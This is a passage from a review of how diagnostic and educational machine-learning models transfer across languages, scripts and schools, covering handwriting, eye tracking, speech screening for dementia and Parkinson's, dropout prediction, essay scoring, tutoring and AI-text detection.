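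Japanese uses Kanji, characters of Chinese origin, alongside two syllabic scripts. A single Kanji can have several readings; 空 can mean "sky" or "empty" and has at least four pronunciations. *Assessing handwriting skills in a web browser* (Inoue, Chen and Ohyanagi, 2024) trained networks to judge whether children had written Kanji correctly. The networks agreed with a human marker about 95% of the time, and children's online scores correlated at 0.86 with their scores on a paper test. The test measures writing skill and does not diagnose a disorder.

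Inoue and colleagues rightly call their technique language-independent, but the trained networks are not. They built the networks from 10,578 images of Kanji, including characters deliberately altered to have missing or extra strokes. Another script would need networks trained on its own images and typical errors. Google's handwriting recogniser already supported Kanji, but it is designed to work out what a writer meant, which makes it poorly suited to detecting mistakes. It accepted more of the wrong characters than the new networks did, with a specificity of 67% to 77% compared with 81% to 84%.

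Work on Hindi is at an earlier stage. Vydeki and colleagues describe a network that Yogarajah and Bhushan designed for features of Devanagari such as vowel signs and joined consonants, and which reached about 86% accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that this figure comes from only 267 images and, like most earlier results in the field, is the share of writing samples classified correctly rather than the share of people. A child who supplies several samples counts several times, and the accuracy per child is unknown.

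### Do motor disorders transfer better than spelling disorders?

If a disorder affects control of the hand, its signs should depend less on the script. Parkinson's disease is a good test because it can make handwriting slow, shaky and small in any language. *Comparison of CNN-Learned vs. Handcrafted Features for Detection of Parkinson's Disease Dysgraphia* (Galaz, Drotar and colleagues, 2022) covers 143 patients and 151 healthy people. Participants wrote a sentence in Czech, English, Spanish or Hungarian and drew a spiral, which requires no language.

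The researchers compared measurements chosen by experts, such as pen speed and pressure, with features that a network extracted from the finished image. They first trained and tested models on each language separately, then trained on three languages and tested on the fourth. The table gives the average balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task and input | Same language | Language not used in training |
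|---|---|---|
| Sentence, pen measurements | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sentence, image | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Spiral, pen measurements | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Spiral, image | 0.62 | 0.54 |

On average, performance barely fell when the language of the sentence changed. Performance on spiral drawing did get worse, although drawing a spiral involves no language. The data for each language came from a different country, with different patients and sometimes a different tablet, and the spiral results suggest that these differences matter. The Colombian patients, for example, had more severe disease than the Czech patients and wrote directly on a screen.

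The sentence result is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The Hungarian sentences came from only 20 people, so the Hungarian model had about 16 people to learn from in each round of testing, while the model trained on the other languages had 181. The extra training data may have offset a loss from the change of language. For Czech, where the model trained on other languages had fewer people to learn from, balanced accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.63 with pen measurements and from 0.65 to 0.54 with images. The test groups were also so small that changing the prediction for one of the eight Hungarian patients moves balanced accuracy by about six percentage points.

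All four languages use the Latin alphabet, so the study tests a change of language, not script. Even its best result in a new language, 0.71, would be too low for most screening. Galaz and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study.

Some of the failures may have come from a badly placed threshold. The model that used pen measurements labelled everyone a patient on Colombian spirals, while the corresponding model on Colombian sentences raised no false alarms but found only 18% of the patients. Either model might still have ranked patients above healthy people reasonably well, but Galaz and colleagues do not report AUROCs, which would measure this.

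A study in Kazakhstan, which is moving the Kazakh language from the Cyrillic to the Latin alphabet, shows how a change of alphabet can shift measurements in this way. In *The transferability of handwriting skills*, Asselborn, Johal and colleagues (2021) asked 190 children in grades 1 to 4 to copy the same five sentences in both alphabets on a tablet. The children had practised Cyrillic for six months to three and a half years. They had never learned the Latin version of Kazakh, but they knew printed Latin letters from English lessons.

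The researchers compared 18 measurements that had been useful for detecting dysgraphia in French-speaking children. Most ranked the children similarly in both alphabets. The rank correlation was about 0.7 in every grade for average pen speed, and ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 for average pressure. Two measures of shakiness transferred poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.31. Of the 72 correlations in the published table, 58 (81%) are statistically significant, although the figure in the text is 90%.

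The absolute values often differed between the alphabets even when the ranking held. In most grades, this was true of the two measurements that had contributed most to detecting dysgraphia in Latin script, both of which describe how pen speed fluctuates. By the Latin standard, the children seemed to write better in Latin script, which they had never practised, than in Cyrillic. A model that kept its Latin threshold could therefore overstate children's difficulties in Cyrillic, at least on these two measurements. Asselborn and colleagues propose learning how each measurement changes between alphabets and correcting for it, but they did not test a dysgraphia model on Cyrillic.

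Cyrillic and Latin are also closely related, and copying a text requires little spelling. A larger change in writing system may cause other problems. Asselborn and colleagues cite a study of Lebanese children who learn Arabic and Latin script at the same time. On a handwriting test used in France, these children scored lower than French children in grades 2 to 5, so using French norms might flag too many of them.

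Drawing tasks do not involve a script. Vydeki and colleagues describe a study by Devillaine and colleagues in which a model used the drawings of 305 children to detect dysgraphia with 73% accuracy. Many handwriting models have higher reported accuracy, though leakage may have inflated some of those figures. Drawing tasks also miss problems that appear only when a child has to turn words into letters.

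Motor disorders should therefore transfer better than spelling disorders, but there is little direct evidence for this. Dysgraphia probably lies between the two, because it can involve both movement and spelling. There is better evidence that the same children tend to struggle in different writing systems. Asselborn and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.64 between Chinese dictation and English spelling among ten-year-olds in Hong Kong. They also cite several studies in which Chinese children who were better at copying unfamiliar scripts, including Hebrew and Korean, were better at Chinese dictation. These results suggest that a model retrained for a new script would have signs of difficulty to detect, but not that the original model would recognise those signs.

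### Eye movements during reading

An eye-tracking test does not require children to speak or write. *Screening for Dyslexia Using Eye Tracking during Reading* (Nilsson Benfatto, Öqvist Seimyr and colleagues, 2016) used eye tracking to identify Swedish children aged nine and ten who were at risk of lasting reading difficulties. Readers with dyslexia typically pause longer and more often, make shorter jumps along the line and return to earlier words more frequently. Researchers have found these signs in several languages, and *Eye-tracking based classification of Mandarin Chinese readers with and without dyslexia* (2022) applies the approach to Chinese.

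The signs may still need a different threshold, or even a different calculation, in each writing system. *RADAR* (2016), a study of a Greek screening method, notes that difficulties with speech sounds tend to be less pronounced in languages with regular spelling, such as Italian, German and Greek, than in English. The method that İleri and colleagues use to count backward eye movements assumes that the text runs from left to right, so on a Hebrew page it would count normal forward movements as backward ones.

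Two research teams have tried their methods in a second language. *RADAR* correctly classified 87.9% of Greek readers on one text, leaving out one person at a time for testing, and also reports an exploratory study in Wales of 31 English-speaking children, 11 of whom had dyslexia. *INSIGHT* tests a method built for a Slavic language on 18 Danish readers with dyslexia and 18 without. The Welsh study comes closest to a test across scripts, because Greek and English use different alphabets. But both alphabets run from left to right, and 11 children with dyslexia are too few to estimate sensitivity well. If the true sensitivity were 80%, the measured value in a sample of that size could easily be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

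Eye movements also depend on how well someone knows the language. *Predicting Native Language from Gaze* (2017) showed that a model could identify people's native language from their eye movements while they read English. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) uses eye-movement recordings to estimate English proficiency. The script of the first language may matter too. *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (2026) compared how well language models predict the time people spend on each English word. Bilingual models did better than a monolingual one for readers whose first language uses the Latin script, but not for those whose first language uses another script.

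A dyslexia model whose training examples of typical reading all come from native English speakers could misclassify limited English as a reading disorder. A child who has recently moved from a Chinese-speaking to an English-speaking school may pause often and reread words because the language and the letters are unfamiliar. To measure how often a model makes this error, researchers would have to test it on second-language readers with and without dyslexia who have had similar amounts of practice in English.

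## Does a test based on speech carry over to another language?

Dementia and Parkinson's disease both affect speech, so researchers have trained models to screen for them from short recordings. These models can use acoustic features, such as pause length, pitch movement and clarity of articulation, or linguistic features, which describe the words and grammar. Acoustic features should transfer better between languages, because hesitation is audible in any language, while a model that has learned which English words patients avoid cannot apply this to Greek. In practice their advantage is uncertain, partly because acoustic features also vary with the room and the microphone.

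### From a recording to a score

Older systems use measurements chosen by experts. A program separates speech from silence and calculates the length of the pauses. A standard set called eGeMAPS adds 88 measures of pitch, loudness, articulation and voice quality. For linguistic features, speech recognition software first turns the recording into text. *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2024) then used the number of words, the number of different words, and the shares of verbs and pronouns, because these can be calculated in both languages. Even such measures need a separate norm for each language. Chinese speakers often drop pronouns that English grammar requires, so a low share of pronouns is normal in Chinese.

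Newer systems use self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0, which learn from large collections of recordings that aren't labelled with diagnoses. During training, the model learns to pick out the content of hidden parts of the audio from several alternatives. To screen for a disease, researchers run recordings through the model, average its outputs over time for each recording, and train a small classifier on the averages. Those averages also carry information about who is speaking and which dataset the recording came from.

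Ikeuchi, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks*, compared which acoustic features were most useful in five datasets covering English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese. The average pause within a speaker's turn was among the top 20 features in four of the five. Speech rate helped mainly when people read aloud or described a picture, and less when they talked about their own lives. In Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words, the models relied on different pitch measures from those that dominated in one of the English datasets. The other English dataset showed no such preference, and the other languages had only one dataset each, so the pitch finding is less secure than the pause finding.

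Ikeuchi and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.79, and did not test any model on another language. Pauses may be informative in every language, but a model that uses them may still need a different threshold for each.

### Dementia detection in a new language

The ADReSS-M challenge of 2023 tested whether models trained on English speech work on Greek speech. The English speakers described a drawing of children stealing cookies in a kitchen, and the 46 Greek speakers in the test set described a photograph of a lion and a cub. Twenty-two of the Greek speakers had dementia or milder impairment. Teams also received eight Greek recordings for development. *An Overview of the ADReSS-M Signal Processing Grand Challenge* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2024) lists 225 English speakers in one place and 237 recordings in another.

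The organisers' baseline classified 34 of the 46 Greek speakers correctly (73.9%). The best of 24 teams classified 40 correctly (87.0%), and two of the five top-ranked teams only 32 (69.6%). With only 46 speakers, the 95% confidence interval for the best result is about 74% to 94%. Each team could also submit five sets of predictions, so the winning score was probably partly due to luck.

Age may also have helped. The Greek patients averaged about 72 years old and the healthy speakers about 66. If ages in each group follow a bell curve, a well-chosen age cutoff would classify about 68% of them correctly without any recording. The baseline used age and sex as inputs, and the second-place entry, *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Alzheimer's Detection From Spontaneous Speech* (2023), used age, gender and education.

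The winning team found that pauses and other disfluencies transferred better than its other acoustic features. Words transferred poorly. When one team used software to turn the Greek recordings into English text and classified the text, its F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) was only 0.55. Luz, Haider and colleagues attribute this to the change of picture, because words about cookies don't help a model classify descriptions of a lion. A model trained on descriptions of one picture could fail in the same way on descriptions of another, even if both were in English.

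The task in the 2024 TAUKADIAL challenge was to detect mild cognitive impairment, a decline less severe than dementia, from 507 recordings of 169 people, about half of them speaking English and half Chinese. Both languages appeared in the training and test data, so the challenge measured whether one system can work in two languages, not whether it transfers to a third.

The official baseline had a balanced accuracy of 59.2%, but this was the best test result among seven feature combinations. The same combination scored 50.9%, close to chance, in cross-validation on the training data. The winning entry, *Multilingual Speech and Language Analysis for the Assessment of Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Perez Toro, Arias Vergara and colleagues, 2024), reached 83% with a separate classifier for each language. Favaro, Cao and colleagues (2024) reached 75% accuracy with features meant to suit any language.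 The test set had only 40 people, so the gap between these two results is weak evidence for separate classifiers. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that several other systems did well in cross-validation but scored below 60% on the test set.

In *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection*, Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) combined English, Spanish, Chinese and Greek datasets. They found larger gaps in accuracy between models trained on the pooled languages and models tested on a language absent from their training. The table gives the range of accuracies across five speech models and four text models.

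| Input | All four languages in training | Tested on a language not in training, after training on three | Same, after training on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 86% to 96% | 62% to 66% | 60% to 63% |
| Text | 85% to 95% | 68% to 72% | 65% to 71% |

Text transferred slightly better than sound here, the opposite of what one might expect. One likely reason is that multilingual text models represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever the language. Girish and colleagues raised the accuracy on unseen languages to 87.0% by combining speech with text and penalising the model for retaining traces of the language. But their datasets differ in more than language. The Spanish speakers read the opening of *Don Quixote* aloud, the English speakers described the kitchen picture, and the Greek recordings came from home-like surroundings.

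Translated data avoid such differences but make the test too easy. *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) uses Arabic and Hindi data translated from English transcripts, so the speakers, the picture and the content are the same. F1 scores still fell from 85% to 76% in English, from 82% to 71% in Arabic and from 82% to 61% in Hindi when the model had not trained on the test language. The 96% for Chinese means little because, by the paper's own account, the Chinese data include no speakers without dementia, so a model that labelled every speaker as having dementia would have scored 100%.

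Most other tests of transfer involve European languages. *Forgotten Words* (2026), which studies Filipino, points out that English and Greek are related and that results for them may not extend to more distant languages or to people who habitually mix two languages in conversation.

### Parkinson's disease in Spanish, German and Czech

Parkinson's disease affects the muscles used in speech, so its signs in speech, like those in handwriting, should depend less on language. Tests often use tasks with little linguistic content, such as holding a vowel or repeating "pa-ta-ka" quickly. In early 2025, *Bilingual Dual-Head Deep Model for Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (2025) found no existing cross-language results for self-supervised models, but several papers have since reported some.

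The most informative study is *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* by Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), because it changes the conditions step by step. They trained classifiers on nine self-supervised models and on eGeMAPS, using recordings of 100 Spanish, 176 German and 100 Czech speakers, half of them patients. Another 40 Spanish speakers were recorded in noisier conditions.

| Change between training and test | Average change in balanced accuracy |
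|---|---|
| Second recording from the same session | −1.9 points |
| Different recording conditions and speakers, same language | −12.5 points |
| New language and dataset | −16.3 points |

Changing the recording conditions within Spanish lowered performance about three quarters as much as changing both language and dataset. The comparison is rough, because results varied widely between models and the last row includes a vowel task that the second row does not. Models trained on clean recordings lost 16 to 19 points on noisy ones, while those trained on noisy recordings lost 7 to 8 points on clean ones. Performance dropped most with the hand-built eGeMAPS measures, in one case by 59 points, which must have left balanced accuracy below chance. Models pretrained on many languages had no consistent advantage over models pretrained on English.

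The German and Spanish patients also differ in their stage of disease. The average time since diagnosis was about seven months for the German patients and nearly 11 years for the Spanish patients. Training a model on the Spanish patients and testing it on the German ones therefore changes both the language and the stage of disease, from advanced to early.

Kopar and colleagues then tested the models on another German group, which included people with dementia and performed different tasks from the first. Of 540 combinations of model, task and training data, only nine separated Parkinson's patients from healthy people even moderately well. All nine also gave people with dementia high scores for Parkinson's. With 18 Parkinson's patients and 18 matched controls, chance alone could produce nine such results, so it is unclear whether these models detect illness in general or very little.

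Training data from patients who speak the target language seem to matter more than data from additional languages. In *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026), the training data contain healthy speakers of the target language but no patients who speak it, so a model could learn to treat the language itself as a sign of health. In *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026), models trained without target-language patients had a severe imbalance between sensitivity and specificity, which largely disappeared once such patients were added to the training data. With those patients included, training on all three languages brought little improvement over training on the target language alone.

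Those experiments compare training on no local patients with training on a full local dataset, so they do not test how much five or ten local recordings would help. The closest evidence comes from ADReSS-M, a dementia challenge that supplied only eight Greek recordings for training. The second-placed entry trained on English, then on batches that mixed English and Greek, and classified 82.6% of the Greek speakers correctly. The ranking does not show how much the eight recordings contributed.

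### What else changes with the language

Datasets in different languages usually come from different hospitals, which use their own equipment. In TAUKADIAL, the English speakers took part by video call, while the Chinese speakers talked into a digital recorder. The Chinese speakers also described different pictures and had to have at least six years of education to take part. If a model does worse in one language, any of these differences may be the cause.

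Recordings can also reveal the diagnosis through something other than speech. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) classified recordings in the Pitt corpus, the main English dementia dataset, almost perfectly from the silent parts alone, according to Jouaiti and Ma's *All I Hear is Noise?* (2026). Girish and colleagues' English data come from the same corpus, so their pooled accuracy of up to 96% may partly reflect the recordings rather than the disease. Cleaning the audio does not necessarily remove these cues. In a cleaned English dataset, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that a measure of echo still differed between patients and healthy speakers in the training data, though not in the test data.

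Jouaiti and Ma repeated the silence test on five other datasets, with mixed results. With wav2vec 2.0, silence gave slightly better results than full recordings for slurred speech caused by neurological disease (weighted F1 of 0.90 against 0.87), but the test set had only about three of the 15 speakers. For depression, both scored 0.74, while always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. In two Parkinson's datasets, silence did clearly worse than speech (0.65 against 0.75, and 0.46 against 0.74). The clearest result came from a stuttering dataset, where a classifier identified the recording location from silence with a score of 0.89. Classifiers can therefore learn a lot about where a recording comes from, although not every published result depends on this.

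The speech task matters because free conversation, reading and picture description make different demands on the speaker. Reading Cervantes aloud also depends on schooling. Age, sex and education alone separated Parkinson's disease from dementia with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75 among Kopar and colleagues' older German participants. The speech models' performance fell to chance after adjustment for these traits.

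### Speaking English as an additional language

In the British study *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) used a virtual agent to ask every speaker the same 14 questions in English, which test memory, fluency, picture description and reading. They tested their models on 219 healthy people who spoke only English and 202 healthy people who also spoke Somali, Chinese or South Asian languages. The models wrongly flagged 13.2% of the English-only speakers and 33.2% of the multilingual speakers.

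The difference came mainly from the words. Classifiers that used transcripts were less accurate for multilingual speakers, especially on memory, fluency and reading questions, while those that used only acoustic features showed no significant gap. When Pahar and colleagues trained on the Pitt corpus instead, the acoustic classifier also showed a significant gap.

Poor transcription does not seem to be the cause. The transcription software's word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken) was 39% for healthy monolingual speakers and 37% to 43% for the multilingual groups. Another speech recogniser, Whisper, had a rate of 60% for Somali speakers, so a test built on Whisper might put them at a further disadvantage.

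Some of the gap may come from age or from recording conditions, as many multilingual participants took the test in busy community centres. However, the training data included other healthy people from each multilingual group, which should have reduced false alarms. The models' sensitivity for multilingual speakers is unknown, because none of those with cognitive impairment could complete the test in English.

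### Speech recognition in reading tests

Automated tests of reading aloud depend on speech recognition even more directly. A child reads a text, software transcribes the recording, and a program compares the transcript with the text to calculate a score, often the number of words read correctly per minute. The program therefore counts transcription errors as the child's reading errors.

Suppose two children, reading in different languages, each attempt 60 words in a minute and read 54 correctly. The software recognises 95% of correctly read words in the first language and 75% in the second, and in both it accepts 30% of misread words as correct. The first child scores 0.95 × 54 + 0.30 × 6, or about 53, and the second scores about 42. If the programme flags everyone below 45, it flags only the second child, though both read equally well. A lower threshold for the second language would compensate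 for the average difference, but a child whose accent the software handles badly would still score too low. Recognisers learn to find the most plausible word, so they can also miss reading mistakes and give a child too high a score.

Zhang, Abdul Latiff and colleagues (2025), in *Automated evaluation of children's speech fluency for low-resource languages*, built such a system for Tamil and Malay. It feeds word and sound error rates, speech rate and the balance of speech and pauses to a language model, which assigns a fluency score using a few examples rated by people. The error rates combine the child's mistakes with the speech recogniser's, so the examples have to come from the same language and recogniser as the speech being scored.

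The human ratings behind these systems also vary. *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025) describes a system that transcribes stories told by four- and five-year-olds to identify children with weak language skills. A speech therapist who reassessed the children scored 80% on the same task in Afrikaans and 70% in isiXhosa. A lower model score in isiXhosa could therefore reflect less consistent labels as well as worse speech recognition.

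Speech recognition improves slowly with more data. The developers of Whisper found in 2022 that, across languages, the word error rate roughly halved for every sixteenfold increase in hours of transcribed training speech. On that trend, a language with 100 hours and a 40% error rate would need 1,600 hours to reach 20% and 25,600 hours to reach 10%. Whisper did worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than expected from the hours of training speech in those languages. The developers link this to the languages' distinct scripts and their distance from the European languages that dominate the data. Hours of adult speech are also an imperfect guide to how well a children's reading test will work, because children have higher voices and pronounce words less consistently. *An End-to-End Approach for Child Reading Assessment in the Xhosa Language* (2025) contributes a new dataset of children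 reading in Xhosa to help address this.

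## Do models that predict or grade students carry over to other schools and countries?

Software that scores a child's reading aloud can compare the recording with the printed text. Most other models in education have no such fixed answer. Schools and universities use them to predict who will drop out, grade essays and detect AI-written text, and in each case the right answer depends on local rules or is hard to establish.

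### Outcomes that depend on the school

Whether a student has failed depends on the local curriculum and pass mark, whereas a tumour is malignant in any hospital. Moving a student model to another school therefore often brings concept shift. *Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* points out that test scores and college enrolment also reflect the quality of schooling. A model trained on them therefore partly learns which schools are good.

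Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 students, 40 of whom would drop out without help, and tutoring keeps 15 of those 40 in school. Only 25 then drop out, and the model looks less accurate because the tutoring worked. A model retrained on the resulting records would learn that such students have a 25% risk, which is true only where schools offer the same tutoring. Treatment can distort medical records in the same way, but doctors can often check a scan against a biopsy before treatment, while a school has to wait years to see whether students drop out.

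No published review appears to count how often researchers test an educational model at a second institution or in a second country. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found little such research on university dropout. Radiology had enough external tests by 2022 for Yu, Mohajer and Eng to review them.

### Moving dropout models between universities

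Gardner and colleagues predicted whether first-year students at four public universities in the United States would enrol at the same university again the following autumn. The models used grades, failed courses, admission test scores, subjects and demographic data. Privacy law makes it hard to share student records, so each university trained its own models and shared only the weights. The researchers tested every model on students who entered in autumn 2019, after the period covered by the training data.

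They compared each university's own model with models from the other three, used singly or with their predicted probabilities averaged. The table gives results for logistic regression, which did best overall.

| University using the model | Students who stay | Change in AUROC, one outside model | Change in AUROC, average of three | 95% margin for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.057 to −0.015 | −0.022 | ±0.03 |
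| B | 57% | −0.041 to +0.004 | +0.025 | ±0.12 |
| C | 94% | −0.094 to −0.043 | −0.050 | ±0.06 |
| D | 98% | −0.039 to +0.019 | +0.003 | ±0.13 |

In three of the 12 transfers of a single model to another university, the model did significantly worse than the local one. Averages of other universities' models never did significantly worse, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that a university with no data of its own can do about as well by using such an average. The evidence for this is good at University A. At B and D, the margins of error are so wide that the average could have scored 0.1 lower than the local model without the test detecting it. University B is small, and so few students leave D that its test data must contain few dropouts.

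To study disparities, the researchers divided students into four groups by sex and underrepresented-minority status, and took the difference between the highest and lowest group AUROC. With local models, this gap ranged from 0.12 at University C to 0.32 at University D. With averaged models, it was slightly smaller at three universities and slightly larger at D (0.36), but none of these changes was distinguishable from chance. The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain, because the highest of four noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest, even if the model ranks students equally well within every group.

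Even a model that ranked students well after being transferred would probably need recalibrating, because 2% of students leave at D and 43% at B.

Conditions in this study favoured transfer because all four universities used the same definition of retention, and the researchers spent a year converting the universities' records to a common format. Gardner and colleagues cite less favourable results from elsewhere. Jayaprakash and colleagues (2014) built an early-alert model that identified 85% of at-risk students at the liberal arts college where it was developed, and between 61% and 84% at four partner institutions. Li and colleagues trained models on US data to predict academic achievement and found that performance fell significantly in less developed countries.

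### Emotion detectors

Some tutoring programs try to detect whether a student is bored, confused or frustrated so they can adapt the lesson. Without a camera or other sensor, a detector has to infer this from the student's answers, pauses and requests for help. These signs may depend on habits that differ between classrooms, so a long pause could mean boredom in one school and careful work in another.

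*Population validity for educational data mining models* (Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues, 2014) compared urban, suburban and rural students. Detectors trained on one group worked poorly on the others. Training on all three groups reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The detectors carried over better between urban and suburban students than from either group to rural students.

Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) found a much smaller problem among 69,174 students who used an online mathematics platform for a school year. They grouped the students by demographic features and by how they used the platform, and a detector trained on one group worked about as well on the others. Training a separate model for each group helped only slightly. The two results are compatible if transfer depends on how a classroom uses the software rather than on who the students are, but neither study separates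 the two.

### When an accurate prediction may not help

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that estimated each middle-school pupil's probability of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The system's AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.86 in the state's early work. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, as did 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

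The state retrained the models every year, but only on pupils whose outcomes it already knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so even its newest examples were five years old. The scores also understated pupils' chances of graduating, more so for White pupils. Among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating, the score was about 0.35 for White pupils and about 0.6 for non-White pupils. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have reached these White pupils before non-White pupils who needed help equally.

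Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to measure whether the labels raised graduation rates. They compared pupils just below the cutoff, who were labelled high-risk, with pupils just above it, who were labelled moderate-risk. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, so any jump in graduation at the cutoff should be the effect of the label. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. That range includes both no effect and a large one, and the estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff. Earlier randomised trials of similar systems were not much more encouraging. One trial in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no change in suspensions or low grades.

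One possible reason is that predicting a student's performance does not improve it unless some action follows, such as tutoring or financial support. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) makes this point in general terms. Wisconsin advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) it did not prescribe what to do for them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did.

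Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that individual scores were necessary. Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Once a model had information about a pupil's school and district, adding test scores, absences and disciplinary records improved it only slightly. They therefore argue that choosing pupils by school and district would have raised graduation rates at least as much as using individual scores. Perdomo called this approach more actionable in an interview with The Markup (2023).

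Perdomo and colleagues assume that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring helps only pupils who are failing mathematics, a school still needs to know which pupils those are. The researchers warn against applying their conclusion to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

### Essay scores and the writer's first language

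Automated essay scoring usually means training a model to reproduce human marks. Older systems counted features such as errors and word choice, whereas a large language model can read the scoring guide and the essay and return a score. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) describes as mixed and inconclusive the evidence on how closely these scores match human ones. Most of that evidence concerns essays in English.

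Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained Google's open model Gemma 3 further on 480 essays about two topics, then tested it on 12,100 essays about eight other topics. The test essays came from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages. The model gave 77.8% of the essays the same band (low, medium or high) as human raters had, and was off by two bands on only two essays. Agreement was between 76.8% and 80.5% on every topic, so the model carried over well to new questions.

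It carried over less evenly to writers with different first languages, which the figures for overall agreement with human graders did not show. Among writers whom human graders placed in the same band, those whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish received automated scores 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese.

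| First language | Agreement overall | Medium-band essays placed correctly | High-band essays placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

The model was about equally accurate for the two groups, so a fairness check based only on overall accuracy would have missed the difference in its errors. It tended to overrate German speakers' medium essays, and it underrated nearly half of the Japanese speakers' high ones.

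The small training set does not explain the pattern, because it contained almost as many essays by Spanish speakers (52) as by Korean speakers (56), yet the model favoured the Spanish speakers and not the Korean speakers. Gayed leaves open two explanations: the model may respond to features of style that the scoring guide does not mention, or the European writers' essays may really be better within each broad band.

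A rough calculation suggests that the width of the bands explains only part of the gap. If scores in each group follow a bell curve that fits its share of low, medium and high essays, the European writers should average only about 0.1 points more in the medium and high bands, and almost no more in the low band. Errors by the human raters could explain some of the rest, since a low mark is more likely to be a mistake when the writer comes from a stronger group. Independent raters could determine how much bias remains by rescoring a sample without knowing the bands.

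Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), whose work Gayed summarises, found a related pattern in a version of GPT-3.5 trained to grade. It was more lenient than human raters towards Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers, and most lenient towards the German speakers. Scores can also drift without any change in the students. Pack and colleagues (2024) found that agreement between four commercial models and human raters declined between two measurements. A school that uses a company's hosted model may therefore need to repeat its checks after each update.

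### Language models that tutor in other languages

*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. The models had to identify the misconception behind a wrong answer in mathematics, choose suitable feedback, and tutor a simulated student without giving the answer away. In a fourth task, they graded translations and had to give a correct translation a higher mark than a copy with one random word swapped in. Average scores across the first three tasks and all six models were 70.9% in English, 63% to 68% in Hindi, Arabic, Farsi and Ukrainian, 55.3% in Czech and 49.7% in Telugu.

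The averages conceal large differences between tasks, even for GPT-4o, the best of the six.

| Task, GPT-4o | English | Arabic | Czech | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the misconception | 97.6% | 95.9% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| Choose feedback | 53.4% | 49.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Tutor a simulated student | 94.7% | 91.4% | 43.8% | 50.1% |
| Grade a translation | – | 98.6% | 98.7% | 77.2% |

GPT-4o did nearly as well in Czech as in English on misconceptions but less than half as well at tutoring, so a school that tested it only on misconceptions would have missed most of the problem. Czech uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script was not the cause. The researchers read the Czech conversations and found that the models switched distractingly between formal and informal speech. However, another language model played the student, and its weak Czech or Telugu may have lowered the scores.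 The mathematics questions were machine translations, some harder to follow than the originals, which could also account for part of the loss.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages are out of date. The differences between tasks are still a reason to follow Gupta and colleagues' advice to test a model on the intended task in the intended language before using it.

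### Detectors of AI-written text

Many AI-text detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. The detector runs the text through a language model, which gives each word a probability pᵢ based on the words before it. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A text's perplexity is 5 if every word has a probability of 0.2, and 20 if every word has a probability of 0.05. Language models tend to produce probable words, so their text has low perplexity, and the detector flags any text below a threshold. But someone writing in a second language may also use common words and simple sentences, which would put their text below the threshold too.

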